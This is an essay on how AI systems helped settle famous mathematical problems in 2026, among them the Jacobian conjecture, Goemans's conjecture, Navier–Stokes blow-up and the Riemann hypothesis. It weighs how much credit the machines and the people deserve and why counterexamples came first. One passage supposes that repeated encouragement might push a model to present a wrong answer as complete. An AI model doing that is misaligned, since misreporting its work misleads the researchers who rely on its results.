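The same picture explains why the determinant is constant. Tao uses only pairs of factors whose resultant, a number calculated from their coefficients, is 1. The resultant is zero exactly when the factors share a root, so fixing it at 1 keeps their roots apart. It also rules out moving a constant from one factor to the other. A slight change to the cubic moves its roots only slightly, so it is still clear which one belongs to the linear factor. The map is therefore reversible near every point, so its determinant is never zero and must be constant. The calculation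 on the plane x = 0 gives its value everywhere.

A pair has five coefficients, and requiring both the resultant and the coefficient of s²t in the cubic to be 1 leaves a three-dimensional set of pairs. Surprisingly, this set can be described by three freely chosen numbers, x, y and z, with polynomial formulas in both directions. That usually isn't possible for a set defined by equations like these. Tao found that there are essentially three types of condition to choose from in place of the one on s²t, and that only one type works, but he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation. In August, *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* gave a criterion that doesn't depend on coordinates. The plane defined by the condition must touch a certain curve, but not as closely as a plane can.

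The map also belongs to an infinite family of counterexamples. Alexis Gallagher used GPT-5.6 to find the family the day after the announcement, and David Speyer explained it geometrically three days later, using the tangent lines of a plane curve. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, extended the idea with help from Claude. For every number of variables above two, he constructed counterexamples in which a typical output comes from as many different inputs as one likes.

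### A route with pencil and paper

Arno van den Essen had worked on the conjecture since 1985. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), he set out to show how someone could have found the map without AI.

He started from the factorization R = x(2 − 3xy − x²z). If the map had a polynomial inverse, substituting the inverse into R would give a single variable, which is never the product of two non-constant polynomials. A map with a constant nonzero determinant and a component that factors this way is therefore a counterexample, even if nobody has found two points with the same image.

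The simplest candidate for such a component is x + x²y, which equals x(1 + xy). It can't work in two variables because its degree is 3, and a theorem of Arne Magnus rules out counterexamples in which either polynomial has prime degree. Van den Essen added a third variable and tried x + x²y + x³z. He assumed that the other two components contain z only to the first power, which makes the determinant quadratic in z. He then set the coefficients of z² and z to zero in turn, choosing the simplest solution he could see each time. That left three unknown numbers, which the remaining equations determined. The result was Alpöge's map with its coordinates rescaled.

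The derivation was not obvious, although it takes only a few pages of elementary algebra. Van den Essen had worked on the problem for four decades without finding it. He chose his third component after looking at Alpöge's, and he knew that a solution existed. Before July, he could not have known whether a failed attempt meant that he had made a poor choice or that the conjecture was true.

### Was it the hardest problem AI had solved?

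New Scientist, in a passage quoted by Human Progress, reported that experts considered the Jacobian conjecture the most difficult mathematical problem AI had solved so far. Smithsonian Magazine quotes Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London as saying it was probably the biggest conjecture in which AI had played a significant role. According to The Next Web, Timothy Gowers said AI had never before solved a problem outside his field that was famous enough for him to have heard of it.

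Saha and Gowers were describing how important or famous the conjecture was, not how hard it was to refute. Much of the work in the 87 years since Keller's paper concerned the two-variable case, which is still open, rather than the search for a three-variable counterexample. Some specialists already doubted the conjecture for more than two variables. Van den Essen suggested in 1997 that it might be true only for two variables, and Edward Formanek wrote in 2011 that there was strong evidence for the two-variable conjecture but not for the general one.

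However, specialists who doubted the conjecture had good reason to look for a counterexample, and none of them found this one. It fit on a postcard, and mathematicians could explain its structure within days, so slow human calculation alone is unlikely to explain why they missed it. Claude, with whatever help Alpöge gave it, found either a useful restriction that experts had missed or another way through a space too large to search blindly.

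### Tens of papers in a week

Tens of follow-up papers appeared within a week, many written with AI help, according to a report by Weinreich cited in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*. Weinreich opposes all use of AI in mathematics. One follow-up concerned the Gaussian Moments Conjecture, a statement about averages of polynomials in normally distributed random variables. Mathematicians had already shown that this conjecture implies the Jacobian conjecture, so it had to be false too.

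According to *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026), its human author told ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro about the refutation of the Jacobian conjecture and asked if the Gaussian Moments Conjecture might have a small counterexample too. The model produced a four-variable counterexample without further human intervention. After seeing that example, Claude Fable 5 found a three-variable one.

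## How much of each discovery was the machine's own?

Two papers from September 2026 refute conjectures with a great deal of AI help, but people did very different parts of the work in each. *Common neighbour conjectures for Saxl graphs fail at every base size* (2026) began as an attempt to prove a conjecture, but a computer search that the authors ran as a test found counterexamples. The authors designed the searches and abandoned the unpromising ones, while Codex wrote much of the code. For *A counterexample to the quantum Hedetniemi conjecture* (2026), an AI system proposed the core argument, and the author verified and simplified it.

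Calling both results AI-assisted hides this difference. A clearer approach is to split research into tasks and ask who did each one: choosing the problem, deciding whether to prove or refute it, choosing how to encode the candidates, generating ideas, pruning, checking, writing up, and judging how significant the result is.

Press reports tend not to distinguish between these tasks. In 2021 New Scientist reported that an AI, Wagner's network, had disproved five conjectures "with no human help". Mind Matters' *Did an AI Disprove 5 Math Conjectures With No Human Help?* (2021) answered "Yes and no". The network generated its graphs by itself, but Wagner had set up the search, and the network found nothing in dozens of other cases.

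### DeepMind's scale

In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (February 2026), Feng, Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a standard way to describe what the AI and the humans each contributed to a result. They rate each result separately for autonomy and significance.

Autonomy has three levels. At level H, people produced the core mathematics and AI gave minor help, such as a literature search. At level C, people and AI each contributed something essential. At level A, AI produced all the core mathematics without essential human intervention. If talking to an AI only inspires a mathematician to find the key idea, the result counts as H.

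| Significance | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Suitable for an olympiad or a doctoral student's exercise |
| 1 | New, but too slight for a research paper |
| 2 | Publishable in a respectable journal |
| 3 | Worthy of one of the five leading general journals |
| 4 | A landmark, such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem |

Feng and his colleagues gave their highest autonomous rating, A2, to a paper on eigenweights, which are constants in arithmetic geometry. Their agent, Aletheia, produced all of the paper's mathematics. They warned that level 2 covers everything from very minor papers to extremely influential ones. They rated Aletheia's solutions to several Erdős problems A0 or A1, and at the time they knew of no autonomous result close to level 3. By Gowers's judgement, the unit distance proof reached that level three months later, since the *Annals of Mathematics* is one of the five journals.

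The scale does not count the choice of problem, which is a large part of a mathematician's job. Feng and his colleagues modelled the scale on the levels of autonomy for cars, which suggests a defence of the omission, since a car can drive itself even if a passenger picks the destination. They write that people contributed only exposition to the eigenweights paper, "aside from posing the original questions". But those questions arose from a paper that Feng had written with two other mathematicians, and finding them took research too.

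The scale also doesn't account for whether the prompt revealed that a statement was false, how many attempts failed, or how much computing the successful attempt took. Feng and his colleagues partly make up for this with "interaction cards" that list what people asked and what the AI returned. The card for the eigenweights paper has three requests, one for each family of cases, and a fully correct answer to each.

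### Fifty-eight words

Suppose a depot ships goods to several customers along one-way roads. A plan that splits each order between routes is easy to compute, but an order may have to travel in one piece. In 1999 Yefim Dinitz, Naveen Garg and Michel Goemans proved that any split plan can be turned into an unsplit one in which no road carries more than its original load plus the size of the largest order. Goemans conjectured that this is always possible without raising the total cost.

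Dmitry Rybin announced a counterexample on 22 July 2026, two days after Alpöge's post about the Jacobian conjecture. The counterexample has three customers, who order 15, 10 and 15 units. Each customer has a free route, which shares roads with the others, and a paid route. The paid routes cost 2, 3 and 2 per unit, so sending any customer's full order by its paid route costs 30. The split plan sends 10, 6 and 10 units by the paid routes, which costs 20 + 18 + 20 = 58.

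In an unsplit plan, no two customers can both use their free routes. Each of the three possible pairs overloads a shared road, though only just:

| Customers on free routes | Load on the shared road | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 40 | 39 |
| First and third | At least 30 | 29 |
| Second and third | 25 | 24 |

At least two customers therefore have to pay, which costs 60. *Independence-System Realisations in Single-Source Unsplittable Flow* (2026) confirmed the result with a program that checks all eight unsplit plans.

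*Goemans's Unsplittable-Flow Conjecture* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reprints the four prompts that Rybin gave ChatGPT, which total 58 words. The first asked for a structured counterexample to the general, non-planar case. The second asked the model to continue, the third asked for a clear strategy based on a deeper understanding of the problem, and the fourth began "It's enough of partial results." The model worked for 53, 89, 94 and 88 minutes on the four prompts, in order.

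The model first built small pieces of network, each meant to create one conflict between routes, and tried to join them, but this kept creating extra routes that removed the conflict. It reported testing 7,248 small networks and 378 larger random ones without finding a counterexample. In the second and third rounds it began to learn from the failures. For example, it showed that no counterexample can have all orders equal. The seven-point network appeared in the fourth round, and the transcript doesn't show how the model chose it. The model then gave the first and third customers equal orders, which left few enough unknowns to handle with three inequalities.

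Ge and his colleagues conclude that the search lay between blind enumeration and a construction guided by theory. They calculate that even with the right network, only about one in 1.2 million choices of orders, splits and costs gives a counterexample. A computer can test a million choices quickly, so a blind search could have found a counterexample once it had the network. Finding the network was harder, because there are about two million ways to place one-way roads on seven ordered points, and nobody knew that seven would be enough.

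Rybin's only specific mathematical hint did not help. This network is planar, meaning it can be drawn without crossings. It has nine roads, and the only non-planar network with nine or fewer joins each of three points to each of three others, which this one does not do.

### A conjecture that a program wrote

Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti, from the 1980s, generates inequalities between numerical properties of graphs. According to *Adaptive Monte Carlo Search for Conjecture Refutation in Graph Theory* (2023), Graffiti tests each inequality on a database of known graphs and proposes it as a conjecture only if all of them satisfy it.

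Graffiti's conjecture 284 was open for about 30 years. Kalak reports in *Grok 4.5 helps disprove 30-year-old mathematical conjecture* that Capy, a research agent running on xAI's Grok 4.5 model, refuted it in under ten minutes during a Slack discussion. The counterexample was the Hoffman–Singleton graph, the 50-vertex graph also used to test AlphaEvolve. The conjecture sets an upper limit on a graph's minimum dual degree, where a vertex's dual degree is the average number of edges at its neighbours. Every vertex of the Hoffman–Singleton graph has seven edges, so its minimum dual degree is 7, above the limit.

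This graph is one of the best known in graph theory, but it must have been missing from Graffiti's database, because otherwise the program would have discarded the conjecture. So the agent completed a test that Graffiti had begun. Remembering the right graph is useful, but a program that checked each graph in a catalogue of famous ones would have found the same answer.

Simple methods have refuted other Graffiti conjectures. Roucairol and Cazenave (2024) ran ordinary search algorithms, with no language model, on 13 that people had already refuted. The algorithms refuted 12 of them in seconds, and also refuted another conjecture, number 197.

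### Ten thousand agents

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth must stay smooth or can blow up, meaning its speed grows without limit in finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had found a blow-up.

The official problem allows an outside force on the fluid, provided the force is smooth. It is easy to write down a motion that blows up and calculate the force that would produce it, but that force usually blows up too. OpenAI's solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches long and thin. The large terms in its equations cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth.

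OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives an unusually full account. On 1 September the company heard a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved. It then assigned agents running on an unreleased model to all the open ones and some easier problems. Some groups of agents received versions of the Navier–Stokes problem that asked for a proof that flows stay smooth, while others received versions that asked for a blow-up.

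About 100 agents spent 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, and found a blow-up that needs no outside force. OpenAI's staff then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents over from other problems and gave them the Euler result. They also had Codex collect the most useful insights from each group and passed these to the others. The successful group had around 10,000 agents and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours formalizing the proof in Lean.

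Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as both autonomous and working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. Both descriptions are right, because the agents found the vortex and the cancellation, while people decided where to concentrate the effort.

It is less clear whether the result answers the intended question. Scientific American points out that the Clay problem is solved as written, but many experts had imagined a fluid with no outside force. That version was soon solved too. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that Alpöge posted a heavily AI-assisted proof of blow-up without a force, with about 600,000 lines of Lean.

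### Who did which task

| Result | Problem | Prove or refute | Representation | Ideas | Pruning | Checking | Writing up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euler's fifth powers (1966) | People | People | People | People | People | Machine | People |
| Wagner's 19-vertex graph (2021) | People | People | People | Machine | Both | Both | People |
| Unit distance (2026) | People | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | Both | Both |
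| Jacobian (2026) | People | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Both | People |
| Goemans's conjecture (2026) | People | People | Machine | Machine | Machine | Both | Machine |
| Graffiti 284 (2026) | Unknown | Unknown | Not needed | Machine | Not needed | Unknown | People |
| Navier–Stokes (2026) | People | People chose to try both | Machine | Machine | Both | Machine | Machine |

The table leaves out judging significance, which people did every time. In the Jacobian row, "unknown" reflects the unpublished prompts.

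Since 1966, machines have largely taken over representing the problem and coming up with ideas, and in the unit distance case the machine also decided to try to refute the conjecture. People still almost always choose the problem. On DeepMind's scale, the unit distance proof, Rybin's counterexample and the refutation of Graffiti 284 would probably all get an A, although refuting Graffiti 284 took only one well-known graph. The Navier–Stokes result could get an A or a C, depending on whether redirecting thousands of agents counts as essential human intervention.

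The credit specialists give does not always match the scale. *Weighted Equitability and Matroid-Constrained Discrepancy* (2026) says that Rybin, "assisted by AI", disproved Goemans's conjecture, even though Rybin contributed almost none of the mathematics.

### "Keep going"

Rybin's last three prompts contain no mathematics. A short script could have sent them whenever the model stopped without a complete counterexample, so one could argue that they weren't guidance.

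The best reply is that choosing to continue is a research decision. After thousands of failed candidates, a mathematician might reasonably have given up or begun to suspect that the conjecture was true, but Rybin's prompts ruled out both. If the conjecture had been true, the same encouragement would have wasted more than five hours and might have pushed the model to present a wrong answer as complete.

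That is a good reason to credit Rybin with the persistence, but not with the network or the inequalities. His first prompt revealed more than the other three because it told the model to look for a counterexample. OpenAI's prompt for the unit distance problem left open whether to look for one. The encouragement in Claude's Jacobian prompt is harder to assess without the rest of the prompt.

Researchers could test whether encouragement amounts to guidance by having a script send the same messages for a mixture of true and false conjectures, without saying which were which. They would then count how often the model reached a correct answer. If the model did about as well as it does with a person, the person's encouragement wasn't contributing any judgement.

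OpenAI's staff did more than encourage the agents working on Navier–Stokes. They decided when to pool the groups' insights and where to send more agents, although the agents produced the insights and Codex selected which insights to share.

### Picking problems that can be solved

Success can depend mostly on choosing a tractable problem. Goemans's conjecture had a counterexample with only eight unsplit plans to check, and a famous graph was enough to disprove Graffiti 284. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) describes recognising which questions matter as the core of research, and by that standard the machines in the table did little of the central work.

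But mathematicians get full credit for solving problems that other people chose. Supervisors give problems to doctoral students, and Erdős posed hundreds that others built their reputations by solving. Machines can pose problems too. The program Graffiti did so in the 1980s with a table of graphs and a simple filter. *Automated conjecturing with TxGraffiti* (2024) recounts how Graffiti became an example in debates about whether machines can be creative.

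Graffiti's filter kept inequalities that looked true, but these were not necessarily the ones mathematicians would care about. A machine with complete freedom might also choose badly by human standards. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) imagines an AI that pursues whatever it finds interesting and develops a separate "AI mathematics", which people may already know or find dull.

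Who chose the problem therefore matters less for who gets credit for the solution than for what the solution is evidence of. A machine without research ability is more likely to solve an easy problem than a hard one, so success on an easy problem has a likelihood ratio closer to 1. Roucairol and Cazenave's searches took only seconds, which is a reason to treat Graffiti 284 as easy. Navier–Stokes was hard, since specialists had failed to solve it for about 90 years. Choosing it also required little taste, because OpenAI tried every open Millennium problem and pursued the first strong result, which a program could do if someone paid for the computing.

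### Borrowed ideas

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working with Alpöge on the same kind of problem before OpenAI started. With help from Claude and Codex, the two found a blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth outside force. Buckmaster credits the basic idea to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had constructed blow-ups with rougher forces. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they had access to the published part of this work.

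People also build on published ideas, as Buckmaster and Alpöge did, and it would be odd to call this research only when people do it. The unit distance proof also used well-known tools, and the new part was seeing that they applied.

The strongest argument for judging machines by a different standard is that readers can usually find out what a person borrowed. Buckmaster, for example, can name the work he started from. As Wood noted about the unit distance proof, if a model gives no sources, nobody can assume that it didn't know the related work. This justifies caution about claims of originality, but not denying that the machine did the work. Choosing the right published ideas and making them fit together is hard, and no person had managed it in the Navier–Stokes case.

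A model could also draw on unpublished ideas. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) reports that Buckmaster had put drafts into Codex and asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on them. He said he did not know whether it had, and accused nobody. OpenAI first said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen his work with Alpöge. It thought it unlikely that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but could not rule this out. It later said that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system in any way. That period includes mid-August, when he and Alpöge obtained their Euler result.

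Buckmaster was also suspicious because OpenAI's proof used a smooth force, a route that almost nobody else he knew was taking. But the official problem includes that route, and OpenAI had assigned every version to some group. Its Euler result also differed, since it used no force. The public evidence therefore doesn't show that OpenAI used the pair's private work.

Three days after the announcement, 25 Fields medallists signed an open letter criticising AI companies for putting speed ahead of verification, attribution and passing on mathematical understanding, according to *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* (Voss, 2026).

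OpenAI did get one thing from Buckmaster and Alpöge: a reason to try. It started its effort because of a rumour that turned out to be about them, and the rumour was wrong. They had solved the version of the Euler problem that includes a force, but neither of the two Millennium problems.

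## Why did the strongest AI results begin with counterexamples?

In May 2026 Timothy Gowers was relieved to learn that OpenAI's model had refuted the unit distance conjecture rather than proved it. In August he tried to work out what that difference means in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026), and observed that the most famous problems AI models had solved so far almost all called for an example or a counterexample. The unit distance and Jacobian conjectures fit this pattern, as do the two results he singled out from the ten OpenAI announced on 1 August. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, lists another refutation from 30 July, of Maxwell's 153-year-old conjecture about how many balance points a set of electric charges can have.

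Gowers knew that models had also proved difficult theorems. But the best of those theorems mostly fell short of the best counterexamples, and he wanted to explain why.

### Two results from August

One of OpenAI's ten results was the first construction of a non-sofic group. A group is a collection of operations that you can combine and undo, such as the ways of shuffling a deck of cards. A group is sofic if you can imitate any finite part of it as closely as you like with shuffles of a finite set of points. The imitation may fail at a small fraction of the points, but different operations must send nearly every point to different places. The whole numbers under addition are sofic. If n points are spaced evenly around a circle, you can represent the number k by turning the circle k places. Turning by 2 and then by 3 is the same as turning by 5, and if n is large, turns by different small numbers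 send each point to different places.

In every case where mathematicians had determined whether a group was sofic, it was. Gowers had gathered from talks that finding a non-sofic group was one of the most important open problems in group theory. Checking such an example takes much more work than checking Alpöge's map, because it requires proving a universal statement, that no finite set, however large, can be used to approximate the group well enough.

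The other result concerns the multicolour Ramsey number R(3,3,…,3), with k threes. This is the smallest n for which joining every pair of n points by a line in one of k colours always produces a triangle with all its sides in one colour. For two colours it is 6. Five points can avoid such a triangle if the sides of a pentagon are red and its diagonals blue, but six points cannot.

For more colours, we can label each point with a string of digits and let the first digit where two labels differ decide the colour of the line between them. If every digit is 0 or 1, one colour per digit is enough to avoid single-coloured triangles, because three labels can't all differ from one another in the same two-valued digit. With k colours, this handles 2^k points. If digits have five values, the pentagon trick uses two colours per digit, which gives 5^(k/2) points when k is even. For 20 colours, this raises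 the number of points from about 1 million to about 9.8 million.

In both recipes, the number of points grows exponentially, since each extra pair of colours multiplies it by a fixed factor. OpenAI's model proved that the true number grows faster than any exponential. Gowers had worked on an equivalent problem long before and had not necessarily expected to see it solved in his lifetime.

According to OpenAI, nobody had made progress on the main result of any of the ten problems for at least a decade, and each solution cost less than $2,000 at the prices of its GPT-5.6 Sol model. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, pointed out that the company didn't say how many problems it had spent $2,000 on and failed to solve.

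### Vinogradov's primes and Gluskin's random shapes

Gowers rejects the explanation that models are good at existence statements, those of the form "some x has property P", because a theorem and an example can have the same logical form.

Gowers's example is Ivan Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. (Gowers leaves out the word "odd", but the theorem needs it.) Formally, Vinogradov found a number N beyond which every odd number is the sum of three primes, and this N is a counterexample to the claim that beyond any number there is an odd number that is not such a sum. Nobody thinks of his result that way. He would have taken a large odd number n and asked how to split it into three primes, and N came out at the end as an afterthought.

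Gowers pairs it with an example from geometry. A norm is a way of measuring length, and its unit ball, the set of points of length at most 1, is a symmetric convex shape. In the plane it might be a disc or a square. One such shape can be stretched, turned or skewed to fit inside another, then enlarged until it covers the other. The distance between the two shapes is the smallest enlargement factor needed across all such fits, which is √2 for a disc and a square.

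Fritz John proved that every shape in n dimensions is within √n of the round ball, so any two shapes are at most √n × √n = n apart. The distances between the standard shapes are at most about √n, far below that limit. In 1981 Efim Gluskin showed that much larger distances occur. He took a set of perpendicular unit vectors, some random unit vectors and the negatives of both, and formed the smallest convex shape that contains them. Two shapes made this way are very likely to be at least cn apart, where c is a fixed positive number.

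Written out in full, the two results look alike:

- Vinogradov: there is an N such that for every odd n ≥ N there are primes p, q and r with p + q + r = n.
- Gluskin: there is a c > 0 such that for every n there are n-dimensional shapes X and Y at distance at least cn.

For Vinogradov, the whole difficulty was making the primes add up to exactly n. Gluskin could easily give his shapes the right dimension, but making them far apart was hard. His result is therefore best understood as a method for producing a suitable pair of shapes in any dimension, which is why mathematicians call it an example.

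Existence problems also come up throughout the proofs of universal theorems. To show that everything with property P has property Q, a mathematician often looks for an intermediate property R that follows from P and implies Q. A special talent for existence statements would also help with finding R, so it can't explain why models did better at counterexamples.

Whether an example is called a counterexample depends on what people believed beforehand. Gowers doubts that many experts were confident that all groups are sofic, so he calls the new group an example rather than a counterexample. The Ramsey result was a counterexample for those who expected exponential growth, but Gowers had weakly expected the opposite.

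### Eight ways to find an example

Gowers's own explanation is that models can draw on an enormous amount of mathematics and work fast enough to make many failed attempts. They should therefore do well on problems where the best approach is to try many fairly standard ideas until one works. He expected people to keep an advantage, for the moment, where the solution comes from working deeper and deeper into one problem. As some support, he notes that experts are often amazed by an AI solution at first, then realise that a suitable specialist could have found the approach with one small hint.

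To see whether this would favour examples, he lists eight ways of looking for one.

| Method | What the searcher does | Does it suit a machine? |
|---|---|---|
| Off the shelf | Tests standard examples one after another | Yes |
| Building | Combines basic examples by standard operations, such as products and limits | Gowers doesn't say |
| Metavariables | Leaves the object unspecified, starts proving that it works, and lets the proof show which properties it needs | Needs judgement |
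| Proving the opposite | Finds a lemma that such a proof would need, then looks for something that breaks the lemma | Needs judgement |
| Successive approximation | Makes a guess, diagnoses why it fails, and guesses again | Needs judgement |
| Just do it | Meets infinitely many easy conditions one at a time, so that no later step undoes an earlier one | Yes |
| Random choice | Shows that a random object works with a probability above zero | Yes, unless the calculation needs a new idea |
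| Generic choice | Shows that the objects that fail are a negligible minority | Yes |

The counterexample to Graffiti 284 was a famous, already known graph, and Gluskin chose his shapes at random. Van den Essen used metavariables in his pencil-and-paper derivation of the Jacobian counterexample: he left several coefficients unknown and solved the equations to find them. Georg Cantor's proof that no list contains every real number is a "just-do-it" argument. It builds a new number digit by digit, choosing each digit so that the number differs from one more entry on the list.

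Some blow-ups in fluid equations from later in 2026 also fit the list. Alpöge and Buckmaster's solution of the Euler equations with an outside force is close to a just-do-it construction. Tao (2026) explained on Mathstodon that their approach keeps adding small, rapidly varying corrections to a flow, and the existing flow amplifies each one until it takes over at the right moment. Their later proof of a Navier–Stokes blow-up without a force follows one of the expected strategies, according to Tao (2026) in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof builds an approximate solution numerically and then shows that an exact solution lies nearby.

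However, models can also use methods from the rows that need judgement. ChatGPT learned from failed networks and left the sizes of the orders open when it refuted Goemans's conjecture, and OpenAI's model considered ways of proving the unit distance conjecture before refuting it. So the dividing line must be how large a search models can manage with these methods.

### A nose for progress

If a problem takes 20 steps to solve and each step offers ten options, there are 10²⁰ routes to try. A computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further in the same time. But a mathematician who can tell at each step that eight of the ten options are hopeless has only about a million routes left. Gowers calls the ability to sense whether an approach is getting anywhere a "nose". He thinks people may keep an advantage on problems whose search tree is too large to get through without ruthless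 pruning.

After discussing open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, he had the impression that it could not yet judge very well which approaches were promising. It often proposed ones that looked much less promising after careful thought. It also often reported that it had reduced his question to a narrower one. This sounded encouraging at first, but after five such reductions there was still no visible progress.

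He gives two reasons why training might not supply what is missing. Models learn from published proofs, which leave out the dead ends and the reasons for abandoning them. And a model that can rely on wide knowledge and fast search has less need to prune than a person does.

Neither reason is decisive, and Gowers doesn't claim otherwise. Human mathematicians don't see much of each other's dead ends either, and they learn to judge which approaches are promising mostly by doing mathematics. Companies also train models by letting them attempt problems and rewarding correct answers, which is a kind of learning by doing. Gowers suggests changing the reward so that a model loses credit for exploring too many dead ends or taking the answer from the literature. Even under the usual reward, a model with limited computing power should solve more problems if it wastes less of that power on dead ends,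 so it already has some incentive to avoid them.

It is hard to test whether a model has a nose for promising ideas, because an idea that seems to come from deep thought may already be in its training data. Gowers proposes giving a carefully designed set of problems to weaker models that have seen less of the literature, then looking for what the problems they solve have in common.

Gowers's standard for a convincing result is a 2016 proof about cap sets, which are sets of grid points with no three in a line. FunSearch found one large cap set, but the main question was how large they can be in n dimensions. Before 2016, the best upper limits were the total number of points, 3ⁿ, divided by slightly more than n. Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt lowered the limit to roughly 2.756ⁿ, using a method that Ernie Croot, Vsevolod Lev and Péter Pál Pach had just invented. Gowers recalls that the new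 limit was far better than the earlier ones and that the method was unlike anything he had thought of trying. Mathematicians, he says, then rushed to find other uses for it. He would be confident that models had cleared the hurdle if one of them produced a proof that surprised him as much, with a method that came to look natural in hindsight but was hard to find by accident.

### Theorems in July, August, October and November

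When Gowers wrote, AI had already produced an important proof as well as counterexamples. In July 2026 it proved the cycle double cover conjecture, one of the best-known problems in graph theory. The conjecture is that if removing any single edge of a graph never disconnects it, then the graph has a list of cycles (closed loops) that together use every edge exactly twice. For a cube, the borders of the six faces form such a list, since each of the 12 edges belongs to two faces. The theorem is about the existence of a list for every suitable graph, so its form is also similar to that of Gluskin's result. But mathematicians expected it to be true, and the difficulty was proving it for an arbitrary graph.

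Two days before Gowers's post, Anthropic announced another theorem. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a certain vertical line. Lamzouri explains in *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* that the problem short of a full proof was to show that a large share of them do. Claude proved that more than two thirds lie on the line and are simple, meaning that they don't coincide with other zeros. Anthropic had asked for a proof of the hypothesis itself and described the theorem as an unintended by-product that extends the reach of mathematicians' ideas, a description that fits Gowers's account quite well.

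The theorems from the autumn are harder to fit into this explanation. On 26 October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presented a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The conjecture is a universal statement about waves and implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. AlphaEvolve had looked for small Kakeya sets on finite grids. The Kakeya conjecture limits how small such sets can be in ordinary space: a set that contains a segment of length 1 in every direction must have the full dimension of the space, even if its volume is zero. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

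On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about 17 million lines of Lean, that he had found with Claude. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day, using several proof checkers, that every step is valid (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). A single nontrivial zero off the critical line would have been a counterexample, and the proof shows that there is none.

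### Algorithms and long paths

Models also continued to find examples. One that OpenAI released on the same day as the local smoothing proof refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. Better algorithms reduce the exponent to a fraction of n, and the hypothesis was that this fraction can't go below some fixed limit above zero. OpenAI's model found a way to go below every such limit. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model had also found an algorithm that does this, on 16 October and without human input.

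An algorithm is a recipe, like Gluskin's construction, and many researchers had relied on the hypothesis to argue that other problems are hard. The result is therefore a counterexample in Gowers's full sense. But anyone who presents such an algorithm also has to prove that it works quickly on every list of conditions.

On 24 November OpenAI released two results about optimisation, which Sophie Huiberts describes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). Linear programming means maximising a linear quantity, such as profit, under linear constraints, such as limited materials. OpenAI's AI found a strongly polynomial algorithm for it, meaning an efficient algorithm whose number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have.

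The other result concerns the shapes that such constraints describe. A cube has six faces in three dimensions, and you can get from any corner to any other along at most three edges. Warren Hirsch conjectured in 1957 that you never need more than n − d edges to do this on a shape with n faces in d dimensions. Francisco Santos refuted this for bounded shapes in 2010 with a single example in 43 dimensions. That left open a weaker conjecture, that the limit is some polynomial in n and d. OpenAI's AI disproved this weaker conjecture. As with unit distances, the disproof requires an infinite family of examples.

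Together, the two results limit how the new algorithm can work. A method that walks from corner to corner along the edges will sometimes need too many steps, so an efficient algorithm has to work differently or at least choose its starting corner well.

### What is left of the asymmetry

| Month (2026) | Result | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| May | Unit distance conjecture | Counterexample |
| July | Jacobian conjecture | Counterexample |
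| July | Cycle double cover conjecture | Theorem |
| August | Non-sofic group | Example |
| August | Growth of multicolour Ramsey numbers | Example |
| August | Two thirds of the zeta zeros | Theorem |
| September | Navier–Stokes blow-up with a force | Example |
| October | Local smoothing conjecture | Theorem |
| October | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Counterexample (an algorithm) |
| November | Riemann hypothesis | Theorem |
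| November | Linear programming | Example (an algorithm) |
| November | Polynomial Hirsch conjecture | Counterexample |

The table contains only famous results, so it can't show how often models succeed at each kind of problem. But the gap between the best theorems and the best counterexamples, which Gowers set out to explain, had closed by November. He had dated his remarks to early August because he expected the models to change quickly.

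Gowers's explanation of why the counterexamples came first is plausible, but there are at least two others. One is that experts who believe a conjecture mostly try to prove it, so a counterexample can go unfound for decades even when it is within reach. Schneier on Security sorts AI's results up to August into new applications of known techniques and counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove. On this account, the early successes are due as much to where people hadn't looked as to what machines do well.

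The other explanation is that some results are easier for people to confirm than others. Anyone could check the Jacobian counterexample in minutes, and the unit distance proof was short enough for people to check. Nobody could have refereed 17 million lines by hand. Mathematicians could accept a theorem with a proof that long only once AI systems could write enormous formal proofs, and Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's last theorem dates from September. Some of the delay may therefore have come from the difficulty of checking proofs rather than of finding the ideas.

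### Has any of the new proofs passed the cap-set test?

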